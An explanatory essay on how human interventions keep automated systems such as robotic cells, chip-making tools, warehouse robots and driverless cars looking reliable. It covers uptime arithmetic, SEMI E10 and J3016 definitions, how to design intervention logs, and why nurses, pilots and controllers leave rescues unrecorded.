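# Counting human interventions in automated systems before scaling them

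## How a system can look reliable because people keep rescuing it

Automated systems in daily use usually still have people nearby or in a control centre, watching through cameras, who free jammed parts, restart programs, correct wrong results or take over the controls. When their help is quick and nobody records it, the machine seems to have achieved the performance figures on its own. A manager who relies on those figures may then install the same machine where there is nobody to help it. Counting interventions beforehand can show how much of the performance comes from people.

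An *intervention* is any human action, on site or remote, that changes, restarts, corrects or replaces what an automated system is doing in operation. A *rescue* is an intervention without which the task would have stopped, failed or caused harm. Many interventions are not rescues. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Switching to manual is an intervention, but she took this to show how much workers value their skill, and nothing in her account suggests that the controls were failing.

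Three more terms help put the count in context. *Exposure* is the amount of operation in which interventions could have occurred, such as hours, missions, picks or miles; thirty interventions in a day is a very different finding from thirty in a year. *Uptime*, which engineers also call availability, is the share of scheduled time recorded as running time. *Hidden compensation* means rescues that keep performance up but are missing from the records managers use to judge the automation.

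### Thirty stops in a shift

Suppose a factory runs a robotic cell (a robot arm with its conveyor and fixtures, inside a guard fence) for a 480-minute shift. The cell stops 30 times, and an operator standing beside it clears each stop in 20 seconds. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Thirty stops of 20 seconds make 10 minutes of downtime, so the cell runs for 470 of its 480 minutes and its uptime is 97.9%. It runs for an average of about 15.7 minutes (470/30) between stops.

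If the operator moves to another building, someone takes 10 minutes to arrive after each stop and then clears it in the same 20 seconds. The robot, its program and the parts on the conveyor have not changed, but the robot now runs for 15.7 minutes and then stands still for 10.3. Uptime is 15.7 divided by 26, or about 60%.

In general, if *R* is the average running time between stops, *W* the average wait for help and *C* the average time a person needs to clear the stop, then

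uptime = *R* / (*R* + *W* + *C*).

Only *R* describes the machine, and even that with a reservation that comes below. *W* depends on how many helpers there are, how near they are and what else they have to do. *C* depends on both the fault and the person. A single uptime figure mixes all of these, so it measures the machine and its helpers together. Here is the same cell with different waits:

| Wait before someone arrives | Uptime | Stops in the shift |
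|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 30 |
| 1 minute | 92.2% | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 74.6% | 23 |
| 10 minutes | 60.3% | 18 |
| 30 minutes | 34.1% | 10 |
| Nobody comes | 3.3% | 1 |

The cell needs about 3.8 rescues per hour of running time, whether an operator is beside it or it has to wait 10 minutes for help. The raw counts in the last column differ, at 30 rescues and 18, because a cell that is standing still cannot stop again, so longer waits leave less time for new stops. Comparing only those counts would make the cell with the 10-minute wait appear to need less help.

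Prompt help also makes it hard to tell a bad machine from a decent one. If the cell deteriorated until it ran only 7.8 minutes between stops, half as long as it does now, uptime with the operator at hand would fall from 97.9% to 95.9%, which a production manager might put down to an ordinary bad week. With a 10-minute wait for each rescue, uptime would fall from 60% to 43%. To reach 97.9% despite that wait, the cell would need to run for about 486 minutes between stops, which is 31 times as long as it does now and slightly more than a whole shift.

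An attentive operator prevents stops as well as clearing them. If she straightens a crooked part before the gripper reaches it, the cell doesn't stop, so the 15.7 minutes for *R* are partly due to her. Without her, *R* shrinks too, which makes 60% an optimistic estimate for such a cell. *C* may also grow. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called over from another building hasn't had that preparation and may well need more than 20 seconds.

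So far the records have been accurate. But suppose the control software logs only stops longer than a minute. None of the 30 stops would be logged, and recorded uptime would be 100%. This is a clear case of hidden compensation, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

A manager who sees 97.9%, or 100%, may order ten more cells for a site where one technician covers the whole building. This is the *scaling error*, in which someone copies the machine but assumes that the helpers are free. The mistake is easy to make because the operator's ten minutes of work in a 480-minute shift is only 2% of one person's time. But the cell gets a person who arrives within seconds at thirty unplanned moments, and that costs much more than 2% of a wage. How many machines one helper can keep running (the *fan-out*) depends on how long each machine runs alone, how long each rescue takes and how often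 two machines need help at once.

In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) list the belief that automation reduces manpower needs as a myth, and point out that operators of a newly automated system also have to monitor it. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give the example of the US Navy's "Human Systems Integration" program, whose founders believed that more autonomous machines would let the Navy crew large vessels with fewer people. They object that a machine able to do its task alone may still perform poorly in fast, shared work because it cannot coordinate with anyone.

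They accept that minimising human involvement is a defensible goal in some settings, such as certain jobs in industrial manufacturing. This seems right, because for a cell that ran 486 minutes between stops, leaving the helper out of the calculation would make little difference. Some machines do replace people, but it is a mistake to scale up a system without checking *R* and *W* to see whether it has.

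### The tasks left over

The idea that automation leaves people with important and awkward work goes back at least to Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. Her paper is mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She based her argument on other researchers' experiments and her knowledge of particular plants, but did not measure how often operators had to step in.

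Her argument starts from a designer who considers human operators unreliable and inefficient and so wants to eliminate them. She saw two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. She added that people who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others. Anyone who counts interventions faces the same uneven reporting. The second irony is that the designer still leaves the operator with the tasks "the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody has asked whether these tasks make up a job that a person can do well, so the operator may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for any of them.

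In her account, people are left with two kinds of work: monitoring whether the automatic system is working properly, and stepping in when it is not, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced. Monitoring is hard because, as laboratory studies had shown, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over is hard because it is usually needed when something has gone wrong. The operator then has to take unusual actions and should be more skilled and have a lighter workload than average, but skills decay when people seldom use them.

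The thirty stops are an easy case by this standard, because everyone can see that the cell has halted and the remedy takes 20 seconds. Bainbridge described a less visible problem, in which automatic control "camouflages" a failure by working against it. As a pipe clogs, for example, a controller can hold the flow steady by opening a valve further, so nobody sees a problem until the valve can open no more. People can hide failures in the same way. An operator who repeatedly frees parts from a worn gripper keeps the output steady, so the wear doesn't show up in the production figures.

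Writing in 1975 about systems such as electric power networks, Bibby and colleagues concluded that "automated systems still are man-machine systems", and Bainbridge adopted their conclusion. Uptime in such a system depends on both the operator and the machine, which is why it changed when the operator left the room. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use the word more strongly, for a solution that makes a problem larger, and credit her with that usage.

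### Why a machine is not a simple substitute

The scaling error rests on the assumption that a machine can take over a human activity and leave everything else as it was, which researchers on human–machine systems call the *substitution myth*. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) wrote that human resourcefulness in dealing with uncooperative machines is "the only reason many of these joint systems perform adequately at all", even though observers tend to blame human error when a system made up of people and machines performs badly. This is very close to hidden compensation, although they were addressing designers, who in their view should make machines whose actions people can see and redirect.

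Bradshaw and colleagues explain why the myth is persuasive. An outsider who watches people using a successful machine sees them do the job faster or better than before, and concludes that the machine has multiplied their ability. The outsider misses that the job has changed. A household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor it and correct it. They conclude that more autonomy calls for different kinds of human expertise and "not always fewer humans". They also cite Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which states that organisations use any improvement to demand a faster or more intense pace of work. In the factory, the operator with 470 free minutes would soon be given a second cell or a stack of paperwork, and *W* would start to rise at the original cell as well.

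Before the factory bought the robot, the operator loaded parts all day at her own pace. Now she waits, watches and deals with thirty interruptions. A staffing plan based on her old job minus the robot's share will go wrong, because the work left to her is different.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticize dividing work by lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that quantitative allocation of who does what fails because the real effects of automation are qualitative, as people adapt their skills and routines to it. Their objection also applies to counting interventions, which is a quantitative account of who does what. It is sound in that a count of 30 does not show how the operator's day has changed. But the claim that a machine runs without help is itself quantitative, and a count of 30 is enough to refute it.

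### What a count can and cannot show

Counting interventions and comparing the count with how long the system ran can show that the system depends on people. If it needs 3.8 rescues per running hour, somebody has to stay close by, which can't be seen from uptime figures.

People sometimes step in when the machine could have managed alone, so a count of interventions can exceed the number of rescues. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the early Mars rovers. NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them because failure would have been so costly, and some of the rovers' capacity for autonomous action went unused. An outsider counting commands from Earth would have measured NASA's caution along with the rovers' limits. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

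The number of interventions can indicate how much a system depends on people, but not how safe it is. Thirty stops may endanger nobody if the robot arm is empty each time, while a cell that stops only twice a shift could be swinging a heavy part on both occasions. Even when nobody intervenes, the system may have failed without anyone noticing.

Aviation shows how much the picture of safety depends on which human actions people record. Holbrook and Null (2023) report in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that analysts have implicated human error in up to 80% of accidents, while observations of ordinary flights indicate that pilots intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of them. The percentages have very different bases. A million flights would include 200,000 with an intervention. Even if one flight in 100,000 ended in an accident, a deliberately high assumption,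 human error would be implicated in up to eight of the ten accidents. A designer who knows only the accident records will want to remove the pilots, because those records leave out the interventions on ordinary flights.

Some of those malfunctions would presumably have come to nothing, so pilots did not necessarily avert 200,000 accidents. The 20% is a count of interventions, and the share that prevented accidents is unknown. Interventions are still worth recording. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) found that organisations rarely collect or analyse data on the everyday judgments that keep flights uneventful. They wrote that without understanding what people contribute, any estimate of how safe an autonomous replacement would be is "incomplete and inherently suspect".

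The count also doesn't measure what the human work is worth. Freeing a jammed carton and shutting down a reactor in time each count as one intervention, while straightening a crooked part before it causes a stop isn't counted at all. A low count can be especially misleading. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work. A plant whose operators step in once a year has an intervention rate close to zero, but it still has to pay for people who know what to do when they are needed.

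## What counts as an intervention and what to record about it

An operator who straightens a crooked part before the gripper reaches it has intervened, because she changes what the robotic cell does next. A factory that counts only stops won't record this. Two factories with the same cell and equally busy operators can therefore report different totals if their definitions differ. Several industries have written their own definitions, mostly for purposes other than measuring how much human help a machine needs.

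### Assists and failures in chip factories

SEMI, the trade association of the semiconductor-equipment industry, first published its E10 standard in 1986 to give chipmakers and their suppliers a common way to measure machine reliability. Trio (1997), in *SEMI E10-96*, recalls that the two sides had used inconsistent terms and methods, which made the reported data inaccurate. The standard's wording has financial consequences because suppliers and users set performance requirements with it when they negotiate purchases and service (Pomorski, *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*).

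The standard sorts unplanned interruptions into assists and failures. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, gives three conditions for an *assist*: a human operator or a host computer resumes the machine from outside, nobody replaces any part except specified consumables, and the machine then runs to its specifications again. Any other unplanned interruption is a *failure*. Each kind has its own average:

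- mean time between assists (MTBA) = interval / number of assists
- mean time between failures (MTBF) = interval / number of failures
- mean time between interrupts (MTBI) = interval / number of assists and failures together

It follows that 1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF, so the more frequent kind of interruption dominates the combined figure.

Suppose the cell with thirty 20-second stops per shift also breaks down once every ten shifts. Leaving out repair time, it runs for about 4,700 minutes in those ten shifts, with 300 assists and one failure. Its MTBF is 78 hours and its MTBA is 15.7 minutes. A supplier could accurately advertise the 78 hours even though somebody has to go to the cell about every 15 minutes.

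Weidman had been the reliability engineer at NEXX Systems, which made machines that deposit thin metal films on silicon wafers. The specification there was an MTBF of 250 hours. A machine could meet it and still need an assist every 15 minutes, or a thousand between failures. His charts plot failures but not assists. In one quarter's list of faults, two entries are controller reboots, which he did not class as failures. That classification makes sense for an engineer deciding which components to redesign, but a manager who wants to run the machine unattended needs to know about every reboot.

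E10 also counts a restart by a host computer as an assist, even though no person acts. It doesn't count an operator's action that prevents a stop, because nothing was interrupted. The abstract of the current edition, from SEMI (2022), lists mean time between failures and two related measures under reliability but doesn't mention assists, so a contract that cites E10 may not cover them. The buyer can write the definition into the contract. E10 also lets a factory add its own sub-states beneath the six basic equipment states, as Pomorski explains, so a plant could record "waiting for an operator" and keep its standard figures comparable with those of other plants.

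### Missions between interventions

Exotec sells Skypod, a system of warehouse robots that bring containers to workstations. In an article promoting it, Exotec defines two measures. Mean missions before obstruction (MMBO) is the average number of missions a robot completes before it meets an obstruction, such as a blocked path or congestion. Mean missions before intervention (MMBI) is the average number of missions robots complete before a person "needs to step in", perhaps to repair a robot or restart the system.

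MMBI is much closer than MTBF to what a manager needs before scaling up a system. Exotec points out that output can hold steady while MMBO declines, and that a falling MMBI may mean growing reliance on operators as equipment wears or sensors drift. But Exotec is a vendor, and the article gives no values for either measure. Exotec (2024) put 99% uptime in a headline, alongside more than a million container presentations a day worldwide. The uptime figure doesn't show how many interventions those presentations required. If each presentation is one mission, an MMBI of 1,000 would mean about a thousand interventions a day, and an MMBI of 50,000 would mean about twenty.

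The wording is also ambiguous. If a container falls into an aisle and a worker picks it up, the event might be an obstruction, an intervention or both. The phrase "needs to step in" also means that somebody must decide whether the help was necessary before counting the event. People can usually observe an action directly, but whether it was needed is a judgement, and a log that mixes observations with judgements will vary with whoever keeps it.

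### Advice and remote driving

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines levels of driving automation for road vehicles, distinguishes two kinds of remote help by who does the driving. In *remote assistance*, a remote person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the automated system continues to do all the driving. In *remote driving*, the person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. The standard avoids the word "teleoperation" because other writers use it inconsistently.

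One of its examples is a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. This counts as assistance, but it would have been remote driving if the assistant had steered the vehicle past the bag. The difference affects how the industry classifies the vehicle. In an example from SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a vehicle is Level 3 if a person drives it remotely through a passing manoeuvre, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out.

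The line between assisting and driving is less clear than the examples suggest. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) points out that an assistant who told the vehicle "that is a bag" would be doing part of the driving task, because recognising objects is part of driving. The assistant is allowed to tell the vehicle to proceed, even though they have the same information in both cases.

Other bodies define remote driving and intervention differently. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention as remote driving, so a person can be driving remotely without touching a control. BSI also requires the remote driver to be beyond line of sight, whereas J3016 treats someone who parks a car by holding a button on the key fob while standing beside it as a remote driver. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, quoted by the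 French transport directorate DGITM (2024), a "remote intervention operator" is not allowed to drive the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to remove a statement that the UN's working group on automated driving had not agreed on definitions, and to explain instead that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing.

These distinctions matter for law and safety, but they are a poor guide to how much help a vehicle needs. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its robotaxi service does not rely on remote drivers, and that its staff answer requests the car initiates. A service with no remote driving could still need any number of these answers. If the car acts on the advice, the person has changed what it does, so the event is an intervention.

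### Choices that change the total

Even if every human action that changes what the machine is doing counts as an intervention, the person keeping the log still has to make decisions during an ordinary shift.

A log of requests for help would include Waymo's remote answers, because the car starts each exchange, but it would miss the factory operator who reaches in unasked. Both count as interventions, and the record should show who started each one. This matters because a helper can do other work if the machine signals at the right moment, but somebody has to watch a machine that never signals.

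If a warehouse robot signals that another robot is blocking its aisle, and the other robot moves before anyone answers, there was no intervention because nobody acted. The count therefore depends on how fast people respond. If the robot always gets free after 10 seconds, a team that answers in 5 seconds will log an intervention every time and a team that answers in 30 will log none, so the robot looks worse with the quicker team. It is better to log every request and count the answered and unanswered ones separately. Advice that a machine rejects, as Waymo's cars may do, belongs with the unanswered requests because it changed nothing, even though it took up a person's time.

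A preventive action counts as an intervention if it responds to something the machine is doing or seems about to do. Scheduled cleaning, loading material and assigning jobs do not count. J3016 similarly excludes choosing destinations and departure times from remote assistance, even if the same person does both.

Counting also requires a rule for where one intervention ends. A camera fault may halt the cell, then halt it again a few seconds after the operator resets it. If the thirty stops in a shift came in ten clusters of three, a supervisor could report 30 interventions or 10, and the average running time between them would be 15.7 minutes or 47. A workable rule is to merge repeated actions when they have the same cause and the machine has not completed a full work cycle between them, and to record the number of actions in each merged intervention.

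The kind of intervention matters at least as much as the number. A person can give advice or approve a step remotely, and can often reset a program that way too, but freeing a jammed part requires someone on site. A full takeover requires someone with the skill to do the machine's job. Thirty approvals therefore call for very different staff than thirty jams. An approval counts as an intervention if the machine would otherwise have waited or done something else, but a click that only acknowledges a message does not count.

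Rework counts as an intervention because a person corrects the machine's result. It is the easiest kind to overlook because it happens after the machine's work appears to be done. For example, an inspector further down the line may find parts that an automated cell fitted the wrong way round and refit them. The cell's software has already logged those parts as finished, so the inspector has to record the rework, with part numbers to link it to the cell.

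Regulators also have to choose which events to count. California's change from reporting disengagements (switches from automated to human driving during testing) to reporting system failures alters which events its figures include.

### One log, three totals

The invented log below covers two hours at the robotic cell. The columns show what each entry adds to three counts: E10 failures, E10 assists and failures combined, and interventions under the rules above.

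| Time | What happened | E10 failures | E10 assists and failures | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:12 | A part jams and the cell halts; the operator frees it and restarts the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 06:25 | The operator straightens a crooked part; the cell keeps running | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 06:40 | The cell halts; the host computer restarts it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 06:58 | A camera fault halts the cell three times in a minute; the operator resets it each time | 0 | 3 | 1 |
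| 07:15 | A gripper finger breaks; a technician replaces it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 07:40 | The robot is about to reject a discoloured part; the operator tells it to keep the part | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 07:49 | Parts bunch up; the operator slows the conveyor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 07:55 | An inspector redoes four parts that the cell had reported as finished | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **1** | **6** | **7** |

A supplier could truthfully report one failure in two hours. The other two totals have only three of the eight entries in common, so their similarity does not mean they confirm each other. The six E10 events include a restart that needed no human help and count one camera fault three times. They leave out the inspector's work and everything the operator did while the cell was running.

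### The event record

It is safer to record the facts of each event and classify them afterwards, because definitions change and a log entry containing only "assist, 06:12" cannot be recounted under another definition. For example, the international edition of J3016, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), already has the status "to be revised". Twelve fields are enough for most purposes. The right-hand column shows their values for one of the cell's thirty stops.

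| Field | What to enter | One stop of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time when the need for help arose | 6 October, 09:42:10 |
| Site | Building and machine position | Plant A, cell 3 |
| Shift | Shift and staffing | Early; one operator beside the cell |
| Task | What the machine was doing | Loading a pump housing into a fixture |
| Machine and software version | Hardware, recent changes, program version | Arm 3, original gripper, program 4.2 |
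| Trigger | The cause, and who or what noticed it | Housing jammed in gripper; the cell halted and lit its lamp |
| Who acted | Role, location and training | Cell operator, on site, trained on this cell |
| Action | Advice, approval, reset, physical handling, takeover or rework; number of actions | Physical handling, then reset; one of each |
| Waiting time | From the need for help until someone starts | 0 seconds |
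| Handling time | From the start of help until the machine resumes | 20 seconds |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards | Cell resumed; housing passed inspection |
| Judged consequence without help | What would probably have happened, and how sure the judge is | Cell idle for the rest of the shift; no damage; near certain |

Waiting time and handling time need separate fields because they correspond to *W* and *C* in the uptime formula, and a new site may change one without the other. Equipment suppliers often quote mean time to repair, which Weidman explains leaves out maintenance delays under E10. Mean time to restore includes those delays, so it will be more useful at a site with few technicians.

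The trigger field should name the cause as well as the symptom, because "Cell halted" describes all thirty stops and doesn't distinguish between them. Weidman grouped 123 failures from two quarters into 65 categories by cause, and could then see which ones kept recurring. For vehicles, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, has published examples of triggers for remote assistance and of the data that may help the assistant. A fleet operator could use that list instead of inventing one. The record should also include the software version, because an update can change how often a machine needs help. Exotec lists updates among the possible reasons for a falling MMBI.

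Under "who acted", a role is usually more useful than a name. If only the most experienced people can handle a certain kind of event, a planner needs to know that before hiring for a second site. The consortium's newer guidance, AVSC (2026), sets out common terms for the training and qualifications of remote assistants.

Operators won't fill in twelve fields by hand for a 20-second stop. At two minutes per form, they would spend an hour recording ten minutes of stops. Software can supply the time, site, shift, task and version, and often both durations. The operator can then pick the trigger and action from short lists, and press a button to log an intervention made without a stop. A reviewer can fill in the last field later, for only a sample if there are too many events. Some events will still go unrecorded, and estimating how many requires separate methods.

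### Judging what would have happened without help

The last field determines whether an intervention also counts as a rescue. Some cases in the two-hour log are clear, because the jam, the camera fault and the broken gripper had all stopped the cell, and the four bad parts would have gone out wrong. The crooked part, the discoloured part and the bunching on the conveyor are less clear, so the log contains between four and seven rescues.

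A judge needs a time limit to decide what would have happened if nobody had helped. A cell that stands idle for one minute may do no harm, while an hour might leave the machine after it without work. The question should therefore state the limit, as in "if nobody had helped before the end of the shift". The limit should suit the place where the manager plans to install the next machine.

*Replay* is the easiest method for software. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the same version of the program, without the person's input, to see what the program would have done. This works only until the person's action changes the scene. For example, once an operator has straightened a crooked part, the recorded camera images show it straight, so the replay cannot show what the gripper would have done with a crooked one.

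*Simulation* can continue past that moment. Engineers rebuild the scene, put the crooked part back and let the simulated robot try to pick it up. They should run the simulation many times with small changes in angle and friction, because a single run makes the outcome look more certain than it is. If the gripper drops the part in 60 runs out of 100, they should record a 60% drop rate. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the model, and models tend to be least accurate for worn grippers, wet floors and impatient drivers, which are among the reasons people step in.

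For many events, the practical method is to ask two people who know the machine what would have happened without help. Each watches the recording up to the moment before help arrived and chooses from a fixed list: the machine would have recovered, stopped, produced a bad result or caused harm, or the rater cannot tell. Neither sees the other's answer or learns how the event ended.

High agreement between raters can mislead because some of it would occur by chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 preventive actions, each calls 60 of them rescues, and they agree on 70 of the 100. If each had picked 60 actions at random, they would have agreed on about 52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). The raters therefore agreed on 18 more actions than expected by chance, out of a possible 48, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.375. Both raters called 45 of the actions rescues, and only one rater did for another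 30. An honest summary would give a range of 45 to 75 rescues instead of the midpoint, 60.

Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. Raters who know that an experienced operator stepped in are likely to assume she had good reason. One check is to mix in recordings, cut at a similar point, of moments when nobody intervened and the cell carried on without trouble. If the raters predict failure for many of these, their verdicts on the real interventions deserve little weight. The check is lenient, since operators presumably left those moments alone because they looked harmless.

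A harder problem is that the machine's behaviour may depend on the help. Engineers who know that an operator is standing by may program a robot to signal for help at the first sign of uncertainty, whereas they would let it make more attempts if no operator were available. "Would have stopped" is then true of the robot as configured today but may not be true of the one sent to the new site. Only a withdrawal test, in which staff deliberately delay or withhold help under safe conditions, can show directly how the reconfigured robot performs, and staff cannot run such a test for an event that might injure someone.

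## Why rescues go unrecorded and how to find the missing ones

A detailed event record is useful only for events that a person or system logs. *Recording completeness* is the share of actual interventions that appears in the records. If operators helped a machine 100 times in a week and the log holds 60 of those interventions, completeness is 60%. Nobody can calculate completeness from the log alone, because unlogged interventions leave no trace in it.

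### How interventions drop out of the record

A logging threshold leaves out the quickest fixes. Suppose two factories run the same cell, which stops 30 times a shift, and both log only stops longer than a minute. Operators take an average of 20 seconds to clear a stop in the first factory and a minute in the second. If the clearing times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), about 5% of stops in the first factory last more than a minute, compared with 37% in the second. The logs will show one or two stops per shift in the first factory and eleven in the second. A manager comparing them would wrongly conclude that the first factory's machine stops less often.

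People also help through channels not connected to the machine. An operator may radio a colleague upstream and ask them to slow the feed, or a remote technician may type the answer into a group chat. Airline pilots told Holbrook and colleagues about crews who had struck a bird and announced it on the shared radio frequency so that the aircraft behind them and the airport staff could act. If the next crew delays its approach, its flight recorder will store the delay but not the warning that caused it.

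Many machine logs have codes for faults but none for human help, and reporting forms for people can have a similar gap. Holbrook and colleagues examined the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a US database of voluntary incident reports. It offered 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the primary problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only four for what the air traffic controller did about the problem. A controller who prevents an anomaly by rearranging the traffic early enough has no anomaly to report.

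A log can even show normal operation when a person has stepped in. In some hospitals, nurses scan bar codes on the medicine and the patient's wristband so that software can check that the right patient gets the right dose. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround to such systems and 31 causes, according to the summary in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck patients' bar codes to computer carts, and some carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines on one cart. The software records valid scans in both cases, although a scan no longer shows that the nurse was at the right bedside.

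These workarounds are interventions, because the nurse replaces part of the automatic check with her own judgement, but not all of them are rescues. When a damaged wristband won't scan, a workaround may get the medicine to the patient on time, but it also removes the protection the hospital bought the system for. The causes persist. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists unusable bar codes on drugs and wristbands, interruptions and incomplete documentation. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, also from 2025, researchers watched nurses give medicines from a printout and sign the electronic record before or afterwards, so even the times in the record may be wrong.

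Operators may also have reasons not to record rescues. Under an output quota, each entry takes time away from production, and if a supervisor treats every logged stop as the operator's mistake, operators will soon log fewer stops. Targets can also discourage people from asking for help in the first place. Staff can underreport without breaking a rule. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, includes a study of nurses who got around the duty to report errors by redefining what an error was.

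### Nurses who solved problems and told nobody

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) reported on 239 hours spent observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The observers noted 194 failures. They classed 28 as errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or needn't have done. The other 166, about one every hour and a half, were problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something else got in the way.

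For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue the patient's care, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. The researchers were lenient in classifying the remaining 7%, counting any behaviour that drew attention to the problem. Other people could therefore have heard about roughly 12 of the 166 problems. A manager who judged the hospital's supply system by what nurses passed on would have been relying on a record that was about 7% complete.

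One night nurse ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took several sets from its stock. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but the other unit had less linen left, and nobody responsible for linen learned of the shortage. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with such failures.

Nurses stayed silent partly because the hospitals had staffed their wards too tightly for them to chase causes. Some of the silence also came from pride. Seven of the nine nurses asked said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle, and *I know I shouldn't but …* also links workarounds to the wish to be a "good nurse". Blame was another reason. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope alone, and raising a problem was likely to make them look incompetent. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*,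 from the US medication safety organisation ISMP, adds that staff who reported small failures risked a reputation as "complainers".

Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". The most experienced nurses, according to the article, were especially good at solving problems and moving on. If factories are similar, the site with the most skilled operators may record the fewest rescues, and a manager looking for a machine ready to run alone would be drawn to that site.

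The study is limited as evidence about automation because it recorded problems such as missing linen rather than robot failures, and most of the problems came from other departments. The researchers chose all but one of the hospitals for their reputations for excellent nursing. The exception, a small community hospital without that reputation, accounted for a third of the observation hours. The interview percentages are based on at most 12 nurses. ISMP also cites Edmondson (2004) for a similar result, with 93% "of all nurses" taking the quick fix. But Edmondson co-wrote the earlier study, where 93% was the share of problems, not nurses, so this is probably a loose description of the same data rather than a replication.

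Research on medication errors also shows that voluntary reports can miss most events. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of intensive care, cites rates of 0.95 errors per patient-day from direct observation and as low as 0.02 from voluntary reporting, which would put completeness at about 2%. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* gives a smaller gap, with direct surveillance and computerised methods finding up to eight times as many events as voluntary reports, which would put completeness at 12% or more. These reviews count errors, not rescues, and they combine studies with different definitions, so neither percentage should be applied to a factory.

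Two papers on medication errors differ on whether unreported events are mostly minor. *Using Positive Deviance to reduce medication errors in a tertiary care hospital* assumes that staff at the hospital it studied underreported the mildest errors but rarely the serious ones. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* concludes that voluntary reporting in general mostly picks up potential harm and minor harm and misses more serious events. A factory would have to check its own missing events before dismissing them as trivial.

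### Ordinary flights and the people who keep them ordinary

The finding that pilots handle malfunctions on 20% of normal flights comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group brought together the US aviation regulator, airlines, manufacturers and the pilots' union. It used data from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights and record threats, errors and how the crew deals with them. The data covered 9,155 flights worldwide, so 20% is about 1,800 flights.

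The original figure is the share of flights on which observers noted a malfunction as a threat. Holbrook and colleagues restated it as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". This is reasonable because the working group wrote that crews must deal with malfunctions, but the observers did not count interventions directly.

The same observations show that crews complete only one flight in ten as they planned it and entered it into the flight management computer. On the other nine, something changes after the crew programs the flight, such as the weather or an air traffic clearance. Reprogramming the computer in response is an intervention, but much of it is ordinary adjustment and is little evidence of whether the automation was failing.

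Accident files give a very different impression. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents the group reviewed, or about four. They were a threat in more than half of the 20 major incidents, where pilots had kept the malfunction from leading to an accident. The group also read 734 ASRS reports and warned that the frequency of such reports doesn't show how often the events happen. It concluded that pilots' positive actions "are rarely noted explicitly". The pilots' union, which had an interest in that conclusion, supplied one of the three co-chairs, but the regulator and the airlines' association supplied the other two.

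Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots and 12 tower controllers to learn why these actions go unrecorded. Ten of the controllers estimated that they adapted to keep operations running at least once per session, which is one of several stints a controller works in a day. Nine said that at least once a week they made decisions not specified by any procedure. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what went right. They explained that adapting to routine disturbances "was their job" and that they might hesitate to report anything less than an extraordinary feat, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud.

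The frequencies warrant caution because the controllers had 33 years of experience on average, and the researchers gave them a presentation on resilience before they filled in a questionnaire about it. The controllers' explanation for not reporting is more persuasive because it fits what they had done with the reporting systems.

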